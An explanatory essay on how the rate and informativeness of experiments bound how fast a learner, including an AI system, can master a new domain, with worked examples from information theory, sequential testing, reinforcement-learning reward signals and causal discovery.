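# How the supply of informative experiments limits how fast an AI system can learn a new domain

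## The claim, and how evidence is measured in bits

A system learning an unfamiliar subject begins with several possible accounts of how the subject works and has to find out which is true. It can rule out some by reading and reasoning. The rest are consistent with everything it already knows, and only new evidence can separate them. To get that evidence, a person or machine must run experiments, such as mixing chemicals or growing cells, and record what happens. Experiments take time and each yields a limited amount of information, so any learner, however intelligent, needs some minimum time to master such a subject.

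The limit matters for AI because computers can speed up thinking more easily than other parts of research. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 slows, keeps its present pace or accelerates dramatically. The dramatic acceleration could happen if, for example, AI systems begin to speed up AI research. How much of that acceleration would carry over to medicine or materials depends partly on how fast experiments can supply evidence.

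Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to answer questions and write code. An agent is an AI system, here mostly a language model with tools, that takes a series of actions and receives the result of each. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the outcomes of its actions and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent.

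### Hypotheses, experiments and bits

A hypothesis is one possible account of a domain, and the hypothesis space is the set of accounts that the learner still considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a simple example in which a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges. If the learner also knows that the shopper bought some of each, the hypothesis space contains four possible purchases, with one, two, three or four oranges and the rest of the money spent on apples. The probabilities that the learner gives these hypotheses before seeing a piece of evidence are the prior, and the probabilities after seeing it are the posterior.

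An experiment here means any action taken to obtain evidence that has a set of possible outcomes and takes time, uses money or carries risk. Asking the cashier is an experiment in this sense. Some experiments are observations, which record what happens anyway, and others are interventions, in which the learner sets the value of a variable. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, children who play more violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. All three explanations predict the same correlation. If a researcher intervened by deciding by lot which children play, the explanations would no longer all predict the same result.

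The unit for measuring evidence comes from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding work of information theory. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the four purchases are equally probable, "more than two oranges?" halves the list and a second question finishes the job, so the learner lacks two bits. For unequal probabilities Shannon used the entropy,

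H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and p is the probability of each. Entropy is the average number of bits still needed to single out the true hypothesis. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for the four purchases it comes to 1.75 bits, a little under two, because the learner already has a favourite. It reaches its maximum, log₂ n for n hypotheses, when all are equally likely, and it is zero only when one hypothesis has all the probability.

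A domain is novel to a learner when the learner's prior leaves open many hypotheses that existing data do not distinguish. The same domain can therefore be novel to one learner and familiar to another.

### The limit as a formula

In symbols the claim is

**T ≥ B / (r × b).**

T is the time the learner needs, and B is the information still missing, in bits. The rate r is the number of experiments run per unit of time, and b is the most information one experiment can yield.

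Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 additives, all equally likely, stops a paint from yellowing. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A laboratory can mix any number of the additives into one batch, expose the batch to strong light and see whether it yellows. That test has two outcomes, so b is at most 1 bit. At two tests a week, T is at least 10 / (2 × 1) = 5 weeks. The laboratory could finish in five weeks by putting half of the remaining candidates into each batch. If it tested the additives one by one, it might need 1,023 tests, which would take almost ten years.

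Changing any of the three quantities changes the limit. Running four tests a week would lower it to two and a half weeks, and so would using a test with four distinguishable outcomes instead of two. If chemical knowledge ruled out all but 64 of the additives, B would fall to 6 bits and the limit to three weeks.

The bound holds because n yes/no results can distinguish at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. Shannon used similar reasoning for the teletype, which has 32 symbols, each worth 5 bits. If it sends n symbols per second, its capacity is 5n bits per second. Shannon called this the maximum possible rate, which actual traffic may not reach. The product r × b has the same form, with experiments in place of symbols.

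The quantity b counts only the information that bears on the open hypotheses. A microscope image may take up millions of bits on a disk, but if it can come out in only two ways that matter to the question, it yields at most one bit.

### One result, in numbers

Few real tests split the hypotheses as cleanly as the paint batches do. Most make some hypotheses more probable and others less. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two hypotheses equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

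A battery pack loses charge too quickly. An engineer thinks the cause must be either a leaking seal, with probability 0.2, or a cracked electrode, with probability 0.8. A vapour test comes out positive in 90% of packs with a leaking seal and, because it also reacts to dirt, in 30% of packs with a cracked electrode. The engineer runs the test and gets a positive result. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds of a leaking seal rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.43.

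The entropy has gone up from 0.72 to 0.99 bits, because the engineer was fairly confident before the test and is now close to 50/50. A negative result would have cut the probability of a leak to 0.03 and the entropy to 0.22 bits. A positive result has a 42% chance and a negative one 58%, so the average entropy after the test is 0.54 bits. The test therefore provides about 0.18 bits of information on average, less than a fifth of the one-bit maximum for an experiment with two outcomes. Shannon showed that learning one quantity never increases the uncertainty about another on average, and leaves it unchanged if the two are independent.

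An experiment is wasted when its result is independent of which hypothesis is true, meaning that every hypothesis predicts the result equally well. Suppose the engineer also finds that the pack runs warm, and that 95% of packs run warm under either fault. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1, so the probability of a leak stays at 0.43. More or better temperature measurements would not change it. Similarly, Niels Bohr's early model of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later theory predict exactly the same value for the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, so even a perfect measurement of the constant cannot distinguish between them.

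### Strong inference

That example comes from *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964), an article in *Science*. It is the best-known statement, in the literature on scientific method, of the idea behind the limit. Platt wanted to know why some fields advance much faster than others, "perhaps by an order of magnitude". He argued that the fast ones, above all molecular biology and high-energy physics, systematically apply one procedure. Scientists devise rival hypotheses, design a crucial experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude one or more of them, carry it out so as to get a clean result, and repeat the process with the hypotheses that remain. He called this "the minimum sequence of steps" for exploring the unknown, and compared it to climbing a tree, where the result of an experiment determines which branch to take at each fork.

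Some of his cases are close to pure one-bit experiments. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled the two strands of DNA by density to test whether they stay together or separate when a cell divides, and found that they separate. One group of physicists searching for a violation of mirror symmetry among fundamental particles thought of its experiment over supper, had rearranged the apparatus by midnight and saw the answer at 4 a.m. In that experiment, both b and r were about as favourable as they get.

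Platt also reports a remark by the physicist Leo Szilard at a 1958 conference, which fits the formula surprisingly well. Someone who does "stupid experiments" and finishes one a year, Szilard said, can take 50 years over how cells synthesize proteins; someone who stops to think will see that there are only about 5 possible ways, not 50. In bits, Szilard's thinking lowers B from 5.6 to 2.3. It does not lower it to zero, and he added that a few experiments would still have to distinguish the five. (How far thought can go in replacing experiments is a matter of dispute.)

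The article is weak evidence that the procedure causes fast progress. Platt measured no rates, and he picked his fields because they were succeeding. He also conceded that the million-dollar running costs of accelerators had forced physicists to plan carefully, which leaves open how much the method contributed. Fudge recounts in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* that *Science* nevertheless reprinted the article a year later, and it still circulates in science departments. The logical half of the claim, that fewer experiments suffice if each excludes as much as it can, needs no historical evidence. Platt described the goal as "a high degree of information per unit time", which is the product r × b.

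### The objection from Duhem and Quine

Platt's procedure assumes that an experiment can exclude a hypothesis. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of the early twentieth century, denied that an experiment alone can do this. To derive a prediction, a physicist needs the hypothesis under test and many other assumptions, including some about the instruments. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

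Duhem's example was the contest between the particle and wave theories of light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault's experiment found the reverse. Duhem argued that this result refuted the optics of Newton and his successors as a whole, and that a determined physicist could have built another system that still treated light as particles. W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge.

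This difficulty arises in practice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets. In 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

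Probabilistic updating handles the problem by treating each combination of theory and auxiliary assumption as a separate hypothesis. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives a simple version in which a failed prediction only rules out the combination where both are true. Suppose the theory has a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary, independently, 0.5. The excluded combination then had a probability of 0.45. Rescaling the other three to add up to 1 lowers the theory to 0.82 and the auxiliary to 0.09, so the assumption that started with less support loses more probability. The entropy over the combinations drops from 1.47 to 0.87 bits, so the experiment was informative even though it refuted neither statement on its own.

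It is disputed whether this solves Duhem's problem. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, examines the standard example, Jon Dorling's reconstruction of a failed prediction about the moon's acceleration. Dorling gave Newtonian theory a prior of 0.9, and gave 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction was too small to matter. He also took the observed result to be 50 times as probable if the auxiliary was false as if only the theory was false. The probability of the theory then falls to 0.897 and that of the auxiliary to 0.003. Mayo replies that swapping the two sets of numbers gives the opposite verdict by the same arithmetic, so one still has to decide who has the right priors. Michael Strevens, himself a Bayesian, also objected in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard solution begs the question, and offered another.

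Mayo is right that the arithmetic cannot supply its own starting point. But her remedy, testing the auxiliary separately and severely before blaming anything, requires more experiments. The main consequence of Duhem's argument for the limit on learning time is that a learner unsure of its instruments may have to run experiments to test them as well as the theory. A value of B that counts only the rival theories can then be too low.

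### What the limit does not assert

The limit applies to how fast a system can learn about the world, not how fast it can think. A proof of a theorem needs no experiment, since the axioms already settle the answer, and a chess program given the rules can improve by playing against itself. Even in an experimental science, faster or better thinking can extract more from existing data and pick more informative experiments, but it cannot confirm its own conclusions. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, a 2026 paper on AI agents in biomedical research, argues that agents make analysis easy, but that their conclusions in the empirical sciences remain hypotheses until experiments confirm them.

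The formula gives only a minimum time for learning, and that minimum may be trivial. Thirty ideal yes/no answers are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, which would take half an hour at one answer a minute, or thirty years at one clinical trial a year. Actual learners need longer because their instruments are noisy, their tests overlap, and important results have to be repeated before anyone should rely on them. The true hypothesis may also be missing from their list. The experiments can then at best show that every listed hypothesis fits badly, and someone has to think of a better one before B has a meaningful value.

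## The fewest experiments that can single out one hypothesis

When the list of hypotheses is complete and exactly one of them is true, simple counting gives the least number of experiments that can identify it. If each experiment has k possible outcomes, a series of m experiments can turn out in at most kᵐ ways. A learner can attach only one final answer to each sequence of outcomes, so a plan that always finds the right one of N hypotheses needs at least N different sequences. That requires kᵐ ≥ N, or

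**m ≥ log N / log k.**

This is the simplest case of an information bound, which is the minimum number of experiments, or the minimum time, that any learner needs. It matches the earlier formula, with B = log₂ N and b = log₂ k. The bound still holds when the learner chooses each experiment based on earlier results, because each choice depends only on outcomes already in the sequence.

The count applies to the worst case. If some hypotheses are more probable than others, a learner can need fewer experiments on average, but no fewer than the entropy divided by log₂ k. Suppose the four fruit purchases have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Asking about them one by one, starting with the most probable, takes 1.75 questions on average, which equals the entropy. However, it can take three questions, while halving the list each time always takes two.

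### Two coin puzzles

In a well-known puzzle, one of twelve coins is counterfeit and weighs slightly more or slightly less than the rest. The solver has a balance with two pans and must find the coin and determine whether it is heavy or light. There are 24 hypotheses, two for each coin, and a weighing has three possible outcomes. Two weighings give only 9 outcome sequences, which is too few to distinguish the hypotheses. Three weighings give 27, and the puzzle can be solved in three.

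The solver first weighs coins 1–4 against coins 5–8. If they balance, the counterfeit is among coins 9–12. The solver then weighs coins 9, 10 and 11 against three of the first eight, which must be genuine. If these also balance, the counterfeit is coin 12, and weighing it against a genuine coin shows whether it is heavy or light. If the scale tips, the counterfeit is 9, 10 or 11, and the direction shows whether it is heavy or light. Weighing 9 against 10 then identifies it.

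If the left pan sinks in the first weighing, one of coins 1–4 is heavy or one of coins 5–8 is light. The solver then weighs 1, 2 and 5 against 3, 4 and 6. If the left pan sinks again, coin 1 or 2 is heavy or coin 6 is light, and weighing 1 against 2 shows which. If the right pan sinks, coin 3 or 4 is heavy or coin 5 is light, and weighing 3 against 4 shows which. If the pans balance, coin 7 or 8 is light, and weighing one against the other shows which. The case where the right pan sinks first is the mirror image. The plan works because the first weighing splits the 24 hypotheses into three groups of eight, and the second leaves no group larger than three.

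Thirteen coins give 26 hypotheses, fewer than the 27 possible outcomes of three weighings, but three weighings are still not enough. The last two weighings can distinguish at most 9 hypotheses, so the first must split the 26 into groups of 9, 9 and 8. No first weighing can do this, because every group has an even number of hypotheses. Weighing four coins against four gives groups of 8, 8 and 10, five against five gives 10, 10 and 6, and other numbers do worse.

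One extra coin that the solver knows to be genuine removes the obstacle. The solver puts five of the thirteen coins in one pan and four plus the genuine coin in the other, which leaves 9, 9 or 8 hypotheses, depending on the result. Three weighings in total are then enough. The extra coin makes a new experiment available without changing the number of hypotheses or outcomes. A bound based on counting outcomes doesn't depend on which experiments are available, so the true minimum may be higher.

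### Tests that exclude one hypothesis at a time

The minimum number of experiments can be much higher when each failed test rules out only one hypothesis. A three-digit padlock has 1,000 combinations, and ten yes/no answers would be enough to identify the right one if the owner could ask questions such as "is the first digit below five?". But the owner can only try one combination at a time, and each failure excludes only that combination, so identifying the right one takes 999 attempts in the worst case. In general, N hypotheses tested this way require N − 1 tests in the worst case.

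The first attempt has a 1/1,000 chance of success, so its result provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for a yes/no test with even odds. Attempts become more informative as the list shrinks, but nearly all of them happen while the list is still long.

How close a science can get to the counting bound therefore depends on whether a single test can exclude many hypotheses at once. The paint laboratory looking for the one additive in 1,024 that stops yellowing could mix half of the candidates into one batch, but if the additives reacted with each other, it might have to test them one at a time. Later sections on active learning and Bayesian experimental design cover how to find tests that split the list of hypotheses well.

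### When results are sometimes wrong

Now suppose the paint test, which has been reliable so far, is wrong 10% of the time, whatever the batch contains. A yes/no result with a 10% chance of error leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about what a perfect test would have shown, so it can provide at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the additives. Finding one additive among 1,024 takes 10 bits, and 10 / 0.53 is 18.8, so the search now takes about 19 experiments instead of 10.

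Running the old plan anyway would be a mistake because it identifies the right additive only if all ten results are correct, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Repeating each test five times and taking the majority result raises that to 92% but requires 50 tests.

Fano's inequality, named after the MIT information theorist Robert Fano, limits how much uncertainty a learner with a given error rate can have left. If a learner names the right hypothesis out of 1,024 in 99% of cases, the remaining entropy can average at most 0.18 bits. This is the sum of 0.08 bits for doubt about whether the answer is right and 0.10 bits for doubt about which other hypothesis is true if it is wrong. The experiments must supply at least the other 9.82 bits, which at 0.53 bits each again takes at least 19 experiments.

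The inequality also gives a minimum error rate for a fixed number of tests. Ten noisy results provide at most 5.3 bits, leaving at least 4.7 bits of uncertainty, so a learner must choose the wrong hypothesis at least 37% of the time, however it plans the ten tests.

### Finding the answer and confirming it

Fano's inequality is a poor guide to how many experiments high reliability takes. If the laboratory accepted only one wrong answer in a million, the inequality would still require just 19 tests, because entropy is only slightly higher at 99% confidence than at near certainty. In practice, moving from 99% confidence to near certainty takes further experiments.

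In 1959 the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed a sequential design for this problem. The learner takes the hypothesis that is currently most probable, runs the experiment that best separates it from its rivals, updates the probabilities, and repeats. *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2013) defines a design's loss as the expected number of experiments plus the probability of a wrong answer multiplied by the penalty for one. It reports Chernoff's proof that, as the penalty grows without limit, the percentage by which his design's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss shrinks to zero.

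They criticize this result for neglecting the number of hypotheses. In the paint example, the experiment that best separates the leading additive from all its rivals is a batch with that additive alone. Chernoff's rule is therefore excellent for checking a likely answer, but with 1,024 equally probable candidates it would test them almost one by one and would typically need hundreds of tests to find the right one.

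Marat Burnashev solved a closely related problem in 1976, for a sender who transmits one of M messages over a noisy line and can see what arrives. His scheme has a phase that finds the probable message and a phase that confirms it, and Chernoff's rule corresponds to the confirmation phase. Naghshvar and Javidi extended his lower bound to the choice of experiments. To leading order, the expected number of experiments is at least

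**log₂ M / I_max + log₂(1/δ) / D_max.**

M is the number of hypotheses, all equally probable at the start, and δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer. I_max, written as b above, is the most information that one experiment can give about which hypothesis is true. D_max is how strongly the best available experiment can favour a true hypothesis over a single rival, measured as the average base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

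In the noisy paint test, I_max is 0.53 bits. D_max comes from a batch that contains only the leading candidate. The batch stays white with probability 0.9 if that candidate is the right additive, and with probability 0.1 if it is not. A white batch therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate is right by 9, and a yellow batch divides them by 9. When the candidate is right, the base-2 log of the odds rises on average by (0.9 − 0.1) × log₂ 9, so D_max is about 2.54 bits.

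A yes/no test can score 2.54 here, even though it carries at most one bit, because the score measures the change in odds rather than the reduction in entropy. Raising the odds from 1,000 to 1 to 9,000 to 1 hardly changes the entropy, which was already close to zero, but it makes an error about nine times less likely.

For 1,024 additives, the search takes about 18.8 tests. Confirmation adds 3.9 tests for an error rate of one in 1,000, or 23 in all, and 7.9 for one in a million, or 27 in all. Near certainty therefore takes few extra tests if the laboratory confirms only one candidate, and most of the tests go to the search. The best experiment also changes along the way. At the start, it is to test a batch of additives whose combined probability is about half, since testing one additive by itself is almost worthless until the end, when it becomes the right test.

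In some problems, a strategy can come close to this bound. Naghshvar and Javidi analyse a search in which, as in the paint example, the error rate does not depend on how many candidates a test includes. Their strategy matches the bound to leading order as both M and the penalty grow. For general noise they have no such guarantee, and they describe the best achievable rate as largely unknown. If each additive diluted the others, so that fuller batches gave less reliable results, the laboratory could not assume it would get down to 27 tests.

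Formulas of this kind are also approximate at realistic sizes. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) compares several classical limits with the measured performance of standard algorithms. In sequential tests between two hypotheses, and in tests that applied Chernoff's rule to items from a national science assessment, the number of observations used was much closer to a bound based on the error rates actually achieved than to the classical limit, so part of the apparent excess reflects extra reliability. When the task was to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, the best algorithms stayed below the asymptotic limit over every period tested, so a leading-order formula can also overstate what a learner needs.

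### Bits per training attempt

Several writers have applied this arithmetic to the training of AI systems. In reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, a checker usually marks each of a language model's attempts at a problem as a pass or a fail. Each attempt is an experiment with two outcomes, so it yields at most one bit of information.

A pass-or-fail attempt yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. For other success rates p, the essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, uses the entropy formula, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), to calculate the most an attempt can yield. The maximum is 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and 0.011 bits at 0.1%. The last figure is the same as for the first attempt at the padlock, and at that rate the model needs almost 90 attempts to gain one bit.

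Showing the model the right answer instead would provide −log₂ p bits, or about 10. The essay's example is a model completing "The sky is". In ordinary training on text, it receives the word "blue" and adjusts. With pass/fail rewards, it might learn that "halcyon" is wrong, then that "serendipity" is wrong, and so on through a vocabulary of about 100,000 entries. Developers can keep success rates in the informative range by ordering problems from easy to hard, or by having a system play opponents of similar strength.

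The longer an attempt runs before it is scored, the less information a model gets per unit of computing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, every token tests its predictions. Ord estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of the process. A reasoning model of 2025 could write more than 10,000 tokens before it received a pass or fail, and an agent on a long task perhaps a million. That is less than one bit per 10,000 or per million tokens, so the information per unit of computing falls by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 compared with pre-training.

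Ord adds that these are upper limits, and that a bit about success at a task may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a careless internet comment. He suspects that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills because it provides too little information to improve a model broadly, but he does not test this.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, also from 2025, explains why the limit holds for policy-gradient methods, the most common family of algorithms for this kind of training. After an attempt, such an algorithm computes a direction in which to change the network to make the same attempt more probable. It then multiplies that direction by a number for how much better or worse than average the attempt did. Only this number depends on the reward, so the update carries no more information about the reward than the number does, however large the network or long the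 attempt. If every attempt fails, the number is always zero and the model learns nothing.

The lab trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. It compared retraining the entire model with LoRA, which leaves the existing weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. As the lab had expected, LoRA learned as well as full retraining, even with only 3 million additional parameters. This fits the one-bit estimate but does not establish it, because the additional parameters could have stored much more. The lab cites research showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give them room for about 6 million bits, or almost 19 per attempt. The lab also cautions that the estimate may hold only for policy-gradient algorithms. A system that learned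 to predict everything it observed during an attempt might gain far more information.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the bottleneck to the single-number reward, not to reinforcement learning as such. When a program crashes, the computer usually reports details of the failure, such as a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. In the paper's method, the model rereads its attempt together with the error message and revises the probability it gives to each token it wrote. Training then moves the original model towards those revised probabilities, so one attempt produces thousands of small corrections. On a set of competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a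 quarter of the attempts. It also found solutions to very hard problems with about a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed, because an error message is informative even when no attempt has succeeded.

Other work makes the same case for richer signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) lists execution traces and expert annotations among them. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a score from 1 to 10 can carry 3.3 bits, while a written critique of 1,024 tokens could in principle carry 17,600. Yet the extra capacity brought a fairly small improvement. Training on critiques raised one model from 78.1 to 80.0 on the main test, and training on scores raised it to 79.2. Ye and colleagues warn that capacity is not the same as usable information, since much of any text is redundant. In some of their runs, the critic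 was also a copy of the model being trained. Such a critic can help the model use what it already knows, but it doesn't provide new evidence about the world the way a crashed program does.

A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information, but developers can raise that limit by recording more of what happens. How much this helps depends on what the extra bits are about. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example of how a small amount of information can be valuable. Choosing the best of eight training runs introduces at most three bits, yet a single bit can be enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

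Training can tolerate such a low b because r is enormous. Thinking Machines Lab counts 5.3 million attempts in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A laboratory running one pass/fail test a week would take about 100,000 years to run that many.

### When the truth is not on the list

All of these bounds assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. If none is, the most efficient plans are the least likely to reveal that. The reliable version of the paint test had 1,024 candidates and ten yes/no results, which can turn out in exactly 1,024 ways, so every sequence of results corresponds to an additive. If no additive works, all ten batches turn yellow, and the laboratory wrongly concludes that the one additive it never put into a batch works. An eleventh test, with that additive alone, would expose the error.

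The twelve-coin plan has some protection of this kind because it uses only 24 of its 27 outcome sequences. If all three weighings balance, none of the 24 hypotheses can be true, and there is likely no counterfeit. Spare outcomes make a plan slower than the counting bound allows, but they can reveal that something is wrong.

Noisy data can make a learner confident in a false hypothesis when the true one is not on its list. An engineer believes that a machine fails in either 10% or 50% of its runs and considers the two rates equally probable. The true rate is 25%. The machine fails 50 times in 200 runs, and Bayes' rule moves the odds to about 2,200 to 1 in favour of 10%. More runs would make the engineer more certain, because the posterior concentrates on the listed hypothesis that best predicts the data, even if none of them is true.

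Letting the learner withhold judgement does not solve this. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2019), in *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing*, study a learner with a fixed number of experiments who may declare them inconclusive, which makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. But they also assume that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The option is meant for weak evidence, and the engineer's evidence looks overwhelming. To discover the mistake, the engineer has to check whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data, not just whether it fits better than the other one. A machine with a 10% failure rate would fail about 20 times in 200 runs, and the chance of 50 or more failures is below one in 100 million.

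## Why some questions can only be settled by intervening

The counting bounds give the maximum information an experiment can yield. When the hypotheses are about causes, as in the example of violent video games, an experiment that only records what happens may yield none.

Each morning, a worker at a fish farm with many tanks notes whether each tank's water is cloudy and whether there is uneaten food on the bottom. Both are true of 41% of tanks, and neither is true of another 41%. In 9% the water is cloudy but there is no uneaten food, and in the other 9% there is uneaten food but the water is clear. The farmer can think of three explanations for why cloudy water and uneaten food usually occur together. Cloudy water may put the fish off their food, rotting food may cloud the water, or warmth, which the farm has no thermometers to measure, may cause both by helping algae grow and reducing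 the fish's appetite.

Each explanation can produce exactly these percentages. If cloudiness causes leftovers, half of the tanks turn cloudy for other reasons, and 82% of the cloudy tanks and 18% of the clear ones have leftover food. If leftovers cause cloudiness, the same numbers apply with the two variables swapped. If warmth causes both, half of the tanks are warm. A warm tank has a 90% chance of being cloudy and, independently, a 90% chance of having leftovers, while in a cool tank both chances are 10%. Then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of tanks have either both cloudiness and leftovers or neither.

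The records therefore cannot distinguish between the three explanations, just as the battery pack's temperature could not distinguish between the two faults. If the farmer considers the explanations equally probable, identifying the right one requires about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) of further information, and a million more records will not reduce that amount.

The farmer could instead toss a coin for each tank to decide whether to filter the water or cloud it with clay. If cloudiness causes leftovers, 82% of the clouded tanks and 18% of the filtered ones will have leftover food. Under the other two explanations, 50% of the tanks in each group will have leftovers, because the coin toss, rather than old food or warmth, now determines how cloudy the water is. If the result is 50% in both groups, the farmer can distinguish the remaining two explanations by adding or removing leftover food at random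 and checking whether the cloudiness changes.

### The do-operator and causal graphs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(leftovers | cloudy) is the probability of leftover food in a tank that happens to be cloudy, which is 82% under all three explanations. P(leftovers | do(cloudy)) is the probability when someone makes the tank cloudy and changes nothing else, which is 82% under one explanation and 50% under the others. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, use the do-operator to define X as a cause of Y if setting X to different values changes the probabilities of Y. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a seller who wants to know what will happen if the price doubles. The seller cannot predict this from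 past sales alone, because customers will react to the new price.

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Setting a variable removes only the arrows that point into it, since its usual causes no longer determine it. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they can produce exactly the same patterns of passive records.

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) compares three causal graphs: the chain a → b → c, the reversed chain a ← b ← c, and the fork a ← b → c. In all three, a and c are related only through b, so they are independent among cases with the same value of b. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities for any one graph into those for the others, so all three fit the same observational records equally well. *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures* (Eberhardt, 2013) points out that intervening to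 set b is enough to separate them. If the first chain is right, only c responds; if the reversed chain is right, only a responds; and if the fork is right, both respond.

Passive records can sometimes reveal which way causation runs. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, a car may fail to start because of an empty battery or a broken starter. Across all cars the two faults are unrelated, but among cars that fail to start, those with a good battery are much more likely to have a broken starter. Neither the chain nor the fork produces this pattern, so both arrows must point into "does not start". Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet.

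Where there are no such meeting points, a lot of information can be missing from observations. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) describes a system equivalent to a row of lamps that are always all on or all off. One lamp switches at random, and each of the others copies another lamp according to a hidden wiring plan. For 16 lamps there are 16¹⁵ possible plans, so identifying the right one takes 60 bits, and watching the lamps reveals none of this information. Switching one lamp off by hand shows which lamps are downstream of it. Information can also be missing in less extreme systems. If all 16 variables are directly linked to one another and every combination of values occurs, the records can fit any of the 16! orders in which the variables might affect each other, which leaves 44 bits missing.

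### How many experiments N variables require

Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how many experiments are needed to find every arrow. They assume that no hidden factor affects two or more of the variables, that there are no feedback loops, and that the sample is not biased by how it was chosen. They also assume that the experimenter can set any variable at random, that the data show exactly which variables depend on which, and that no influences cancel out, an assumption called faithfulness.

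Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, consider experiments that set one variable at a time. For more than two variables, N − 1 experiments are always enough, and no plan can guarantee success with fewer, even if it uses earlier results to choose the next experiment. With 16 variables, 15 experiments are needed. The first three show which pairs have a direct link, because for any pair, at least one of the three sets neither variable. Each experiment also gives the direction of every link to the variable it sets. The arrow points to the linked variable if that variable responds, and the other way if it doesn't. The sixteenth variable needs no experiment because all its links are to variables already set.

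Fourteen experiments might not be enough. If the two variables that the experimenter never set both affect all the others, no result would show which of the two affects the other.

Setting many variables at once requires far fewer experiments. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, a 2005 paper by the same three authors, gives a worst case of log₂ N + 1 experiments when the number of variables, N, is a power of two, which is 5 experiments for 16 variables. One way is to number the variables in binary from 0000 to 1111. The first experiment sets the eight variables whose first digit is 1, each by its own coin toss. The second sets those whose second digit is 1, and so on for all four digits. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment sets one variable and leaves the other free to respond.

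These four experiments all set variable 1111, so they cannot distinguish a variable that affects 1111 from one that has no link with it. A fifth experiment, in which the experimenter records the variables without setting any, can. Fifteen variables need only four experiments, because none of them has to be numbered 1111. If the experimenter can set at most four of the 16 variables at once, the worst case rises to seven experiments.

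So few experiments are needed because each one produces a whole pattern of responses. Setting eight variables and leaving the other eight free tests the direction of 64 pairs at once. If only the order of 16 fully linked variables is unknown, the four interventions supply all 44 missing bits, an average of 11 bits each.

### Total and direct effects

A grower finds that fertiliser raises a plot's tomato yield by 2 kg. This is its total effect, the change in yield when the grower sets the fertiliser and lets everything else respond. The fertiliser also causes 20 more weeds to grow, and each reduces the yield by 0.2 kg. Without the extra weeds, the yield would have risen by 6 kg, which is the direct effect. If each weed reduced the yield by 0.3 kg, the total effect would be zero, and the fertiliser would seem to do nothing. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cancellations.

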